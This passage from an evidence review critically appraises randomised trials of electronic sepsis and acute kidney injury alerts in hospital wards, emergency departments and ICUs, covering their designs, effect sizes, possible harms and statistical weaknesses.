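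The published confidence interval also looks too narrow. A trial that randomised individual patients and recorded the same number of deaths would have given an interval of about 0.78 to 0.93 around the estimate of 0.85, almost exactly what was reported. A stepped-wedge trial should be less precise, because its analysis has to separate the alert's effect from differences between wards and changes over time. In a trial with nine equal steps, fully removing those differences and changes leaves about a third of the information, which would widen the interval to roughly 0.73 to 1.00. The published analysis therefore seems to have gained much of its precision from comparing different wards or different periods, and the pandemic could have distorted both comparisons.

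The changes in treatment also seem too small to explain the fall in deaths. At a relative risk of 0.85, the alert would have prevented about 165 deaths. In the 12 hours after an alert, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 14.4% of patients with a visible alert and 6.8% of those with a silent one, or about 330 additional patients. Lactate tests rose from 10.3% to 14.2%, or about 170 additional patients. It is hard to believe that the alert saved one life for every two additional patients who received fluids. Staff may also have examined patients sooner or watched them more closely, which these figures do not measure.

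In *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) set the even more ambitious original target of detecting a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. They assumed that half of the patients with alerts had sepsis, that these patients accounted for 90% of deaths after an alert, and that earlier treatment would halve those deaths.

The benefit also appeared in the patients a sepsis alert should help least. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports that deaths fell among patients with and without a documented infection. One reader on Sensible Medicine noted with concern that outcomes also seemed to improve in patients who never triggered an alert. Training could explain this by improving care for everyone on a ward, but so could a general improvement over time.

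Cifu also objected that the researchers counted only deaths in hospital. Patients with visible alerts had slightly shorter stays (a median of 3.7 days against 3.9), so a few more of their deaths may have happened after discharge. This criticism is fair but probably matters less than the problem of time.

Another reader asked why the researchers had not randomised individual patients, which would have avoided most of these disputes. This was probably feasible because the software could already run silently, although managers could not have given ward-level feedback in the same way. SCREEN is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that a ward alert with training and feedback can reduce deaths. The planned analysis without Covid wards is a better guide than the main result to how much the pandemic affected the findings.

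### Intensive care use and possible harms

| Outcome in SCREEN | Visible alert | Silent alert | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Vasopressor treatment | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.93 (0.84–1.03) |
| "Code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
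| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

The ratio for vasopressors is a relative risk and the others are odds ratios, which are nearly the same for outcomes this rare.

Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change after adjustment, so if the alert saved lives, it probably did not do so by sending many more patients there. By contrast, unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter with CONCERN, a warning based on nursing records. The fall in vasopressor use with the sepsis alert is consistent with staff treating some patients before their blood pressure collapsed.

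The most worrying result is the increase in dialysis, about one additional patient for every 140 admitted. That is more than the deaths the alert supposedly prevented, so even if some of the patients it saved later needed dialysis, they can't account for all of the increase. The alert could have caused harm by prompting clinicians to give more fluids or drugs that damage the kidneys. Covid can also injure the kidneys, so the increase may reflect pandemic cases that the model did not fully adjust for. In that case, the same error would probably have made the alert's effect on mortality look worse than it was.

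A code blue is an emergency call for a patient who appears to be in cardiac arrest. Staff who had just completed sepsis training might have called for help sooner, so the increase in calls may not mean that there were more cardiac arrests.

The evidence on harm from antibiotics is contradictory. *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, rose by about one case for every 700 patients. But multidrug-resistant organisms, which antibiotics also encourage, became less common. Both results were barely statistically significant, and infection control changed greatly during the pandemic. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% received a new antibiotic during their ward stay if the alert was visible and 72.2% if it was silent. However, their antibiotic orders in the first 12 hours did not clearly increase, and across all patients, the number of days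 without antibiotics was almost the same in the two groups.

Comparisons limited to patients with alerts need particular care. The software identified 17.6% of patients in the silent group but only 14.6% in the visible group, even though the visible group had more Covid, which often causes fast breathing. Nurses may have recorded borderline readings differently once they knew that a breathing rate of 22 could trigger a pop-up. If so, the patients with visible alerts differed slightly from those with silent ones.

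### Two ward trials without a detectable benefit

A trial at Stanford's teaching hospital, published in 2019, avoided confounding by changes over time by randomising individual ward patients to a visible or silent alert. The alert required all of three SIRS signs, a sign of organ dysfunction and a sign that doctors suspected infection. When a patient in the visible group met these criteria, the software texted a "crisis nurse", an intensive care nurse who helped with deteriorating patients around the hospital. It also texted the patient's doctors if they were on a medical team, but surgical teams had opted out.

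Doctors ordered a new antibiotic within three hours for 35.0% of the 595 patients with a visible alert and 36.7% of the 528 with a silent one. The hospital stopped the trial at 1,123 of the planned 3,000 patients because it wanted to give everyone the alert. The result is still fairly informative because the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about seven percentage points lower with the alert to four higher, only just includes the four-point increase the researchers had hoped for. In-hospital mortality was 6.2% with the alert and 6.8% without, but the trial was much too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

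The alert was correct about 61% of the time, compared with 41% at Vanderbilt. Its main weakness was that 66% of patients were already taking broad-spectrum antibiotics, while in the Vanderbilt ICU 48% were on antibiotics of any kind when the alert went off. A ward alert can therefore come as late as one in intensive care, especially if the rule requires signs that doctors already suspect an infection.

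The researchers also asked doctors about individual alerts. In 26 cases where a chart review had confirmed severe sepsis, 58% of the doctors said the alert did not reflect a real change in the patient. Only two used the hospital's sepsis order set, and only two gave the recommended volume of fluid. The most common reason for giving less was fear of overloading the patient with fluid, so some doctors disagreed with the recommended treatment even though the alert was correct.

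In the other trial, published in 2026, Keim-Malpass and colleagues tested a general warning of deterioration on a heart ward in Virginia. They found that it did not increase the time patients spent free of serious events. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The display updated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, using heart monitor signals, laboratory results and vital signs. If the score rose by two or more within three hours, the guidance suggested that a nurse examine the patient and consider telling a doctor. The researchers expected each nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts, so too many warnings are unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

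The outcome measure may have hidden a small effect. Each patient's score was the number of hours free of a serious event over 21 days, up to 504. Anyone who went home without an event received the full 504, and anyone who died received zero. Most patients probably scored the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also reassigned groups of beds every two months, which made contamination between the groups likely.

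The warning itself seems to have been accurate. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* describes an analysis of more than 10,400 patient visits in which the tool still predicted deterioration well during the pandemic, years after its development.

### Faster antibiotics in emergency departments

A 2022 trial in a single American emergency department showed the clearest reduction in waiting time for antibiotics. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial, which randomised 598 patients with sepsis, in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. In the alert group, a machine-learning model placed a flag in the record that did not interrupt the doctor's work, and the software automatically messaged a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours under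 standard care.

They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. A gain of 1.6 days seems large for antibiotics given 42 minutes sooner. The pharmacists may have improved treatment in other ways, such as the choice of drug, or chance may have exaggerated the difference. Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at low risk of bias, so the evidence for faster treatment at this hospital is reasonably convincing. However, the trial can't separate the flag's effect on speed from the pharmacist's.

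A 2024 trial in a Thai emergency department showed a smaller effect. The researchers randomised shifts to either a machine-learning alert on a shared screen or a conventional rule-based alert. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour with the machine-learning alert and 60.1% with the rule-based alert (p = 0.04), rising to 94.5% and 89.0% within three hours (p = 0.02). The median wait for antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the machine-learning alert, at 46 minutes compared with 50.

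These p-values match those from a simple calculation that ignores similarities between patients on the same shift. A design effect as small as about 1.1 would make the one-hour result non-significant. Taj and colleagues were also concerned that the groups were unequal in size and that staff identified patients when they already knew which alert was in use. The trial suggests, but does not firmly establish, that a better prediction rule can speed up treatment slightly. It provides no evidence on whether either alert is better than no alert.

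The results in children were less encouraging. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial of a machine-learning warning in four children's emergency departments. The models ran when a child arrived and again after two hours, and identified children at high risk of shock who did not yet have it. Of the 200,354 visits during the trial, 1,331 involved a concern about sepsis and met the other criteria for analysis.

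The primary outcome was treatment with both an antibiotic and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of sepsis being suspected. It occurred in 39.0% of children in the alert group and 38.9% in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07 (0.61 to 1.88), so the data are compatible with a treatment rate under alerts of anywhere from about 28% to about 54%. The estimate for progression to shock was similarly imprecise (0.53 to 2.46).

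The primary outcome was the time from suspicion of sepsis to treatment, so it missed the main way the warning could help, which was by prompting earlier suspicion. If a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 instead of 11:00 and treats the child 50 minutes later in either case, the child is treated an hour sooner but the measured time is still 50 minutes. Clinicians said the tool was valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months later, but a hospital can't rely on staff approval as evidence that a warning improves treatment.

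### Recipients, actions and starting delays

The table compares the trials of sepsis alerts and reminders by who received the message and how much room there was to improve treatment. It includes the reminder trial described earlier, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*.

| Trial | Recipient | Purpose of the message | Treatment in the comparison group | Treatment with the message |
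|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi wards (SCREEN) | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and doctor | Prompt an assessment | Fluids within 12 hours: 6.8% | 14.4% |
| Stanford wards | Crisis nurse and some doctors | Prompt a bedside visit | New antibiotic within 3 hours: 36.7% | 35.0% |
| American emergency department | Treating clinicians and pharmacist | Identify sepsis and involve the pharmacist | Median wait for antibiotics: 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
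| Alternating-week reminders | Treating clinician | Complete missing treatment before a deadline | Whole bundle ordered on time: 21.1% | 29.6% |
| Thai emergency department | All staff, on a shared screen | Identify sepsis | Median wait for antibiotics: 50 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Children's emergency departments | Treating clinicians | Predict septic shock | Antibiotic and fluid within 1 hour: 38.9% | 39.0% |

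Alerts can save more time where delays are longer. In the American emergency department, patients in the comparison group waited three hours, and the alert saved 42 minutes. Thai patients waited less than an hour and were already covered by another alert, so there was much less to gain. Hospitals may also be more likely to test a system when they know that their care is slow. According to the ISRCTN registry entry for a sepsis reminder at Massachusetts General Hospital, the project was undertaken partly because the hospital had met the national standard for sepsis care in 47% of cases in 2018, compared with an average of 55%.

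But an alert does not always help when treatment is slow. About six in ten children in the control group did not receive both treatments within an hour, yet the warning made no detectable difference. At Stanford, the remaining third of patients, who were not on broad-spectrum antibiotics, could still have benefited, unless their doctors had good reasons to wait.

The two most convincing improvements came from messages that did more than point out possible sepsis. One also went to a pharmacist, and the other warned clinicians that time was running out to complete treatment for a patient they already thought was septic. The crisis nurse at Stanford is a weak counterexample because the nurse, though experienced and with time to respond, could order blood cultures and repeat lactate tests but not antibiotics, which were the primary outcome.

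These comparisons between trials only suggest what makes an alert work, because the hospitals also differed in their patients, software and existing standards of care. None of these trials randomised who received the alert or what action was attached to it. The NewYork-Presbyterian trial of pop-ups for nurses and prescribers can directly test whether it matters who receives the alert. Nobody has yet compared the same alert with and without a pharmacist.

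A trial that began in February 2026 will compare two kinds of warning at eight University of Maryland hospitals, with a target of 150,000 patients, according to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025). One warning is a score that predicts sepsis in the next four hours. The other is a score that predicts deterioration in general, meaning cardiac arrest, death, an emergency team call or an unplanned move to more intensive care. Both appear as a coloured number from 1 to 4. Units will have one score, both or neither, and will switch over at staggered times, in a stepped-wedge design. The researchers could find out whether a specific sepsis warning adds anything to a general one.

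The trial excludes patients who already have a sepsis diagnosis, which should avoid some of the late alerts seen at Stanford. Its primary outcome is only how soon staff measure vital signs after a score rises from 1 or 2 to 3 or 4. Treatment times and deterioration events are secondary outcomes. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the primary outcome in December 2027 and on the secondary outcomes a year later.

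## Alerts for acute kidney injury

Researchers have tested kidney injury alerts in several large randomised trials, and the alerts did not improve the main patient outcome in any of them. Most of the evidence comes from wards, because the main trials enrolled patients across whole hospitals. About a third of the patients in ELAIA-1 were in intensive care, and just under a quarter in its successor, ELAIA-2. In both trials the alert had much the same effect in intensive care as elsewhere. A trial in Nanjing is the most relevant to ICUs because 61% of its patients were in intensive care, and its researchers also found no benefit.

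Unlike the Vanderbilt sepsis trials, most of these trials enrolled enough patients to rule out a large benefit from the alerts. They are less informative about whether better kidney care helps patients, because most of the alerts changed care only slightly.

### A text message in Pennsylvania

In the first randomised trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, Wilson, Shashaty and colleagues (2015) assigned 1,201 adults with kidney injury to an alert and 1,192 to usual care (*Automated, electronic alerts for acute kidney injury*). According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the software paged the patient's clinician and a pharmacist within an hour. The message linked to a website with the KDIGO guideline.

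The primary outcome was a ranked composite of death, dialysis and the largest relative rise in creatinine over seven days. For this kind of outcome, researchers rank all the patients from worst to best, starting with those who died, then those who had dialysis, then everyone else by how much their creatinine rose. They then test whether one group tends to rank worse than the other. This avoids counting a small rise in creatinine as equal to a death, and it uses information from every patient. But since most patients neither die nor need dialysis, the result depends mainly on creatinine.

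The two groups did not differ on this outcome. The odds ratio was 1.16 for death (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.68) and 1.25 for dialysis (0.90 to 1.74). Both estimates are slightly unfavourable to the alert but compatible with chance.

The alert also did not change treatment. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports no difference in specialist consultations, creatinine tests or prescriptions of drugs that can damage the kidneys. Because the alert, a page with a link to a guideline, did not lead to better care, the trial can't show whether better care would have helped.

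In a later analysis of the same data, researchers used a statistical model to identify the patients an alert might help most. These were patients whose injury develops slowly, including older people, women and those with a low baseline creatinine. This is plausible because creatinine can rise from a low baseline and still look normal. However, in the much larger ELAIA-1 trial, the alert's effect was similar in men and women, at all ages and at all levels of baseline creatinine, although the researchers examined each characteristic separately and the model combined them.

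### A pop-up that was harder to miss

In ELAIA-1, the alert appeared each time a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart while the patient met the criteria. Once a clinician agreed or disagreed that the patient had kidney injury, the alert stopped for 48 hours, but only for that clinician. A median of seven clinicians opened each patient's chart during the trial, and the software generated about 38 visible or silent alerts per patient.

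The pop-up let the clinician add kidney injury to the patient's problem list with a click. It also linked to an order set, a prepared list of blood tests, urine tests and kidney imaging to choose from. Wilson and colleagues left treatments such as intravenous fluids out of the order set to keep its risk minimal. The alert gave no advice about the individual patient, such as which drugs to stop.

| Outcome in ELAIA-1 | Visible alert (3,059 patients) | Silent alert (2,971 patients) |
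|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluid infusion ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Received an NSAID within 24 hours | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Progression, dialysis or death within 14 days (primary outcome) | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

NSAIDs are painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can reduce blood flow to the kidneys.

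The relative risk of the primary outcome was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The researchers had decided in advance that only a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians. The interval excludes any reduction of more than about 7%, so the alert's effect across these hospitals taken together was clearly below that threshold.

The trial is much less informative about kidney care. The alert led to fewer than four additional patients in every 100 receiving fluids. Even if fluids had prevented a bad outcome in one in three of those patients, the rate of the primary outcome would have fallen by only about one percentage point, which the trial could easily have missed.

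At randomisation, 1,923 patients (32%) were in intensive care. Wilson and colleagues found a largely similar effect in these patients and in the rest. If about a quarter of the ICU patients had the primary outcome, the confidence interval for them alone would extend about 15% in either direction, so a moderate benefit or harm in intensive care is possible.

### More deaths at the non-teaching hospitals

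At the two non-teaching hospitals in ELAIA-1, 59 of 379 patients with a visible alert died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 with a silent one (8.6%). The relative risk was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72, p = 0.003). At the four teaching hospitals it was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

The investigators first suspected that the alert had caused deaths by leading doctors to give too much fluid, which can flood the lungs. Kidney specialists who discussed the trial at NephJC, an online journal club, raised the same concern. But differences in fluid orders did not explain the deaths, and neither did breathing rate or blood oxygen, which would worsen in a patient with too much fluid. The investigators also examined drugs, specialist consultations, the seniority of the clinicians who saw the alert, and the number of other alerts they had to deal with, but none of these explained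 the deaths.

The trial had no data to test the remaining explanations. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more urgent work. It may also have led them to intervene unnecessarily, perhaps because they feared being sued for not acting on a warning they had seen. Larger hospitals may have had better safeguards against errors, such as checks on drug doses. These explanations are all possible, but any of them would fit almost any unexplained rise in deaths.

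Wilson and colleagues argue that chance is an unlikely explanation. They cite the low p-value and note that the death rate under usual care (8.6%) was the same as the rate at these hospitals two years before the trial, so the control group did not have unusually few deaths. They also note that slightly more patients died with the alert in the Pennsylvania trial (7.7% against 7.1% at 14 days), but this adds very little evidence because the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

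There are good reasons to be more sceptical about the difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. Before alerts began at either of the two hospitals where more patients died, the researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those divisions will show a striking difference by chance.

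The p-value for the contrast in deaths between teaching and non-teaching hospitals was 0.001, but this is valid only if the researchers chose the grouping beforehand. Scheffé's method, a standard correction for comparisons chosen after the fact, raises it to about 0.055, close to the 0.05 from the researchers' own test for any difference among the six hospitals. The evidence that the alert's effect on deaths varied among the hospitals is therefore borderline.

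Two other features of the data weaken the case for harm. Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start lowered the relative risk at the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31), so part of the excess came from an imbalance between the groups. The non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths in the alert group than the control group's death rate would predict, but the teaching hospitals had about 27 fewer. If the alerts had no effect, chance variation would produce this kind of pattern. Treating only the excess as a real effect of the alerts would need a justification.

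Wilson and colleagues call the result hypothesis-generating and say it would be premature to blame non-teaching status. That is fair, but hard to reconcile with their statement that the assumption of minimal risk had proved wrong. A better conclusion is that the trial did not establish harm, but that nobody should assume an alert is harmless. The trial's safety board reviewed the data four times without analysing the hospitals separately, so it had little chance of noticing the problem. Future boards could easily include that analysis.

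### Telling doctors which drugs to stop

The same group then tested a more specific alert. In ELAIA-2, described in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the software looked for patients with kidney injury who had an active order for at least one of three types of drug:

- NSAIDs, which guidelines strongly recommend stopping
- renin-angiotensin-aldosterone system (RAAS) inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure and heart failure, and which guidelines only suggest that doctors consider stopping
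- proton pump inhibitors (PPIs), which reduce stomach acid, and which guidelines on kidney injury do not mention

Between August 2020 and November 2021, the researchers randomised 5,060 patients at four hospitals to an alert about these drugs or to usual care. Many patients were taking more than one of the drugs, so they appear in more than one row of the table.

| Drug type | Patients | Stopped within 24 hours with the alert | Stopped under usual care | Relative rate of stopping (95% confidence interval) |
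|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSAIDs | 1,553 | 82% | 79% | 1.04 (0.99–1.09) |
| RAAS inhibitors | 2,679 | 71% | 62% | 1.14 (1.08–1.21) |
| PPIs | 3,298 | 22% | 17% | 1.26 (1.10–1.45) |
| Any of the three | 5,060 | 61.1% | 55.9% | 1.08 (1.04–1.14) |

The alert had the least effect on the drugs with the strongest case for stopping, because doctors already stopped most of them. It had more effect on RAAS inhibitors, but experts disagree about whether stopping these drugs helps. RAAS inhibitors lower the pressure that drives filtration in the kidney, which slows the removal of waste, but they may also improve blood supply to kidney tissue.

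Progression, dialysis or death occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% of those under usual care (relative risk 0.92, 0.83 to 1.01, p = 0.09). This result is less clearly negative than ELAIA-1's. The best estimate is about one fewer bad outcome for every 46 patients, but the interval runs from a 17% relative reduction to almost no difference.

Just under a quarter of the patients (1,158) were in intensive care. The effect did not differ significantly between them and the other patients, but it did vary between the four hospitals (p = 0.03). Together with the borderline result in ELAIA-1, this suggests that the effect may depend on the hospital, although neither trial shows why.

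Among patients on NSAIDs or RAAS inhibitors, the alert had no detectable effect on outcomes. Among those on PPIs, 27% had the primary outcome with the alert and 31% without it (relative risk 0.88, 0.79 to 0.98, p = 0.02). *10 tips on how to use dynamic risk assessment and alerts*, a 2024 review, discusses this result under a heading that links reduced PPI use to better outcomes, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

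Of every 100 patients on a PPI, the alert led about five more to stop the drug, and about four fewer had progression of their kidney injury, dialysis or death. If stopping the drug explained the whole difference, it would have prevented one of these outcomes in four of the five extra patients who stopped, which is not believable. In the researchers' own analysis, stopping the drug accounted for only 11% of the benefit, with a wide interval of 3% to 45%.

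They suggest that PPI use may identify sicker patients who benefit from kidney alerts for other reasons. Chance is at least as good an explanation. Subtracting the PPI patients from the totals leaves patients not on PPIs, of whom 15.9% had the primary outcome with the alert and 14.8% without. A simple test of whether the alert's effect differed between patients on and off PPIs gives a p-value of about 0.11.

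The alert seems to have been safe. The researchers had worried that stopping NSAIDs would leave patients in pain, stopping RAAS inhibitors would raise blood pressure, and stopping PPIs would cause stomach bleeding. They found no significant difference in pain scores, opioid prescriptions, blood pressure or blood transfusions.

### A hospital-wide programme in Britain

Other researchers have treated the alert as one part of a larger effort. *An Organisational Level Programme of Intervention for Acute Kidney Injury* (Selby, Casula and colleagues, 2019) describes a stepped-wedge trial in five British hospitals. Each hospital introduced an alert, a checklist of basic kidney care (a "care bundle") and staff training. A biochemist also telephoned the ward about stage 2 and stage 3 results, so staff could learn of serious cases even if no one had opened the screen showing the alert.

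The researchers checked the notes of 1,048 patients to see whether care had changed.

| Care given | Before the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognised the kidney injury | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| Staff assessed the patient's fluids | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Staff reviewed the patient's drugs | 60.1% | 71.3% |
| Urine test | 37.4% | 64.7% |
| Staff used the care bundle | 0% | 40.2% |

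These changes are much larger than those in ELAIA-1, but the programme did not reduce deaths within 30 days across 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. Overall mortality was 24.5%, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21). At that mortality, the interval excludes a fall of more than about 1.7 percentage points. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of 3.2 points, which earlier before-and-after studies had suggested was possible.

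The median hospital stay fell by 0.7 days from about nine, and longer stays shortened by more. Selby and colleagues regard this reduction as a real benefit of better care and point out that episodes of kidney injury also became shorter.

Increased testing may also explain the shorter stays. Recorded kidney injury became 12% more common during the programme, probably because trained staff ordered more creatinine tests and found cases they would previously have missed. If these extra patients were less ill, they would lower the average stay even if nobody went home earlier. By a rough calculation, if about three quarters of them stayed for less than nine days, they would reduce the median by roughly 0.7 days, which is the whole reported effect.

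Selby and colleagues reply that cases at all three stages increased by the same proportion, and that mortality should have fallen if the patients had been less ill. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out that the extra patients were less ill. Each stage covers a wide range of illness, and if the extra patients had half the usual mortality, the odds ratio for death would fall only to about 0.93, which is inside the published interval. The shorter stays are therefore promising but uncertain, especially with only five hospitals.

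The trial can't show whether the programme reduced the need for intensive care. The researchers had planned to count days in critical care beds, but technical problems prevented them from collecting the data.

A smaller trial, *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, also combined an alert with a care bundle. It enrolled 200 people with heart disease and randomised them in groups rather than individually. Kidney function did not differ between the trial arms.

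### Individual advice from a kidney team

Kidney injury has many causes, so a general checklist may be too crude. A dehydrated patient needs fluid, whereas a patient with heart failure may need less. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), Aklilu, Menez and colleagues therefore had experts write advice for each patient. The alert went to a physician and a pharmacist rather than directly to the clinicians treating the patient. Within an hour, the two reviewed the case and wrote a note with recommendations on tests, fluids, potassium, acid balance and drugs.

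The researchers randomised each patient after the team had written its note, and released the note only for patients in the intervention group. This design is useful because it shows how much of the advice clinicians would have followed without seeing it. Within 24 hours, clinicians carried out 33.8% of the recommendations in the intervention group and 24.3% in the control group.

Among 4,003 patients at seven hospitals, 19.8% of the intervention group and 18.4% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, received dialysis or died. The difference was 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 3.8), with positive values favouring usual care.

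This result counts against the idea that alerts fail only because they give no advice, but the team changed care very little. It made an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient, and clinicians carried out 9.5 percentage points more of them when they could see the note. That is about one extra action for every three patients, and many of those actions may have been tests. Clinicians ignored or postponed two thirds of the advice, even though specialists had written it for each patient.

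Aklilu has said the group plans to focus future studies on patients at high risk of severe injury and on particular types of kidney injury, according to ConsultantLive's *KAT AKI tailored EHR alerts fail to improve AKI management*. The trial's public dataset, *Data from: Early, individualized recommendations* (2026), does not record who was in intensive care, so outside researchers can't use it to analyse those patients separately.

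### Trials with many intensive care patients

No randomised trial seems to have tested a kidney injury alert in intensive care alone. The closest is a pilot that Wu, Chen and colleagues ran for five months in Guangdong, southern China, in ICUs, coronary care units, and heart medicine and surgery wards (*Value of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury in high-risk wards*, 2018). About 200 of the 875 patients with confirmed kidney injury were in the ICUs.

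The alert was right about nine times in ten, compared with 41% of the time for the Vanderbilt sepsis alert. High accuracy was easier to achieve for kidney injury because a rise in creatinine is part of its definition, so the software mostly had to calculate the change in creatinine. The researchers then excluded cases such as patients already on long-term dialysis.

Doctors recorded kidney injury as a discharge diagnosis in 7.9% of patients with an alert and 2.7% of those without. In the ICUs the figures were 9.0% (11 patients) and 5.1% (four patients), numbers so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the units, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often when there was an alert (9.0% against 3.7%), but rates of dialysis (9.9% and 9.3%) and death (9.0% and 8.1%) were similar.

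The Nanjing trial is much more informative. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,208 patients who developed kidney injury in one hospital, 1,338 of them in intensive care. The software texted the clinician up to three times per patient. The message gave the creatinine result, the kidney specialists' phone number and short general advice: optimise blood pressure and circulation, stop unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys, adjust antibiotic doses, and use dialysis if needed.

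This alert changed care far more than the American ones did.

| Outcome in Nanjing | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within two days | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Urine test within two days | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Repeat creatinine test within two days | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Received an NSAID within three days | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Died in hospital | 19.9% | 17.7% |

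The primary outcome was the largest fall in estimated filtration rate, a measure of how much blood the kidneys clean each minute, over the following week. The median fall was 3.7 ml per minute with the alert and 2.9 under usual care (p = 0.24). The confidence interval for the difference runs from a benefit of 0.8 ml to a harm of 3.0 ml, which excludes the 1.9 ml benefit the researchers had hoped for.

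Patients in this trial did no better even though staff responded to the alerts, whereas in most alert trials a null result could mean that staff did not respond. Perhaps the usual first steps in treating kidney injury do little once creatinine has risen. Alternatively, the general advice may have led staff to give fluids to patients who did not need them, offsetting the benefit for those who did.

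The software could not apply all the researchers' criteria, so they later excluded more than half of the 4,536 randomised patients. This is a weakness because excluding patients after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. However, many of the exclusions depended on facts that the alert could not have changed, such as earlier kidney disease, and the remaining groups were similar in size and health.

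The results for intensive care were no better than those for the wards. The alert had no significant effect on kidney function or deaths in any subgroup. In the surgical ICU, patients in the alert group had higher odds of dialysis (odds ratio 1.54, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.20), and their doctors consulted kidney specialists more often (24.3% of patients against 18.2%). The extra consultations may have led to the extra dialysis, and it is unclear whether that dialysis was necessary. Li and colleagues found the increase in dialysis in an unplanned analysis of many subgroups, so it may be a coincidence. They note that dialysis was also more common with alerts in one surgical subgroup of the Pennsylvania trial, but those patients were on wards.

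### Why creatinine rises late

All of these alerts depend on creatinine, which rises slowly when the kidneys fail because muscle produces it at a fairly steady rate. If filtration suddenly falls by half, the blood creatinine level is unchanged at first and rises only as new creatinine accumulates in the body's water.

A simple model gives a sense of the delay. If C₀ is the starting level, F is the new filtration rate, V is the volume of body water and C₁ is the level at which production and removal balance again, then the level after t hours is:

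C(t) = C₁ − (C₁ − C₀) × e^(−Ft/V)

A hypothetical older patient has 40 litres of body water, a filtration rate of 4 litres an hour and a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dl. The KDIGO rule requires a rise of 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours.

| Sudden loss of filtration | Level that creatinine eventually reaches | Time until it has risen by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.20 mg/dl | Never quite |
| A third | 1.35 mg/dl | 16 hours |
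| Half | 1.80 mg/dl | 8 hours |
| All | Keeps rising | 3 hours |

This patient could lose a quarter of their kidney function without ever triggering an alert. Waiting for the next blood test adds to the delay. Suppose filtration halves at midnight and staff take blood at 06:00 each day. The first sample shows creatinine of about 1.13, a rise of 0.23, which is too small to trigger the alert. The alert comes with the next day's sample, 30 hours after the injury. More frequent blood tests in an ICU shorten the wait. But ICU patients often receive litres of fluid, which dilutes creatinine, and very ill patients produce less of it, so the rise can be slower than in the model.

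The cause of the injury may have ended before a blood test shows a rise in creatinine. Low blood pressure during an operation, for example, could damage the kidneys hours earlier. Faster software would hardly help, because the median patient in ELAIA-1 entered the trial half an hour after meeting the criteria for kidney injury. Almost all of the remaining delay therefore came from the time creatinine takes to rise and the timing of blood tests.

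Clinicians can get round this problem by measuring substances that damaged kidney tissue releases earlier, and using them to decide who needs kidney protection, or by predicting the injury. In the most recent of these trials, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) tested prediction at the University of Chicago. A machine-learning score identified patients at risk of stage 2 injury whose creatinine had not yet risen. In the intervention group, a kidney specialist examined the patient, wrote structured advice and spoke to the treating team within six hours. In the control group, specialists became involved only if the creatinine rose or the team asked for them.

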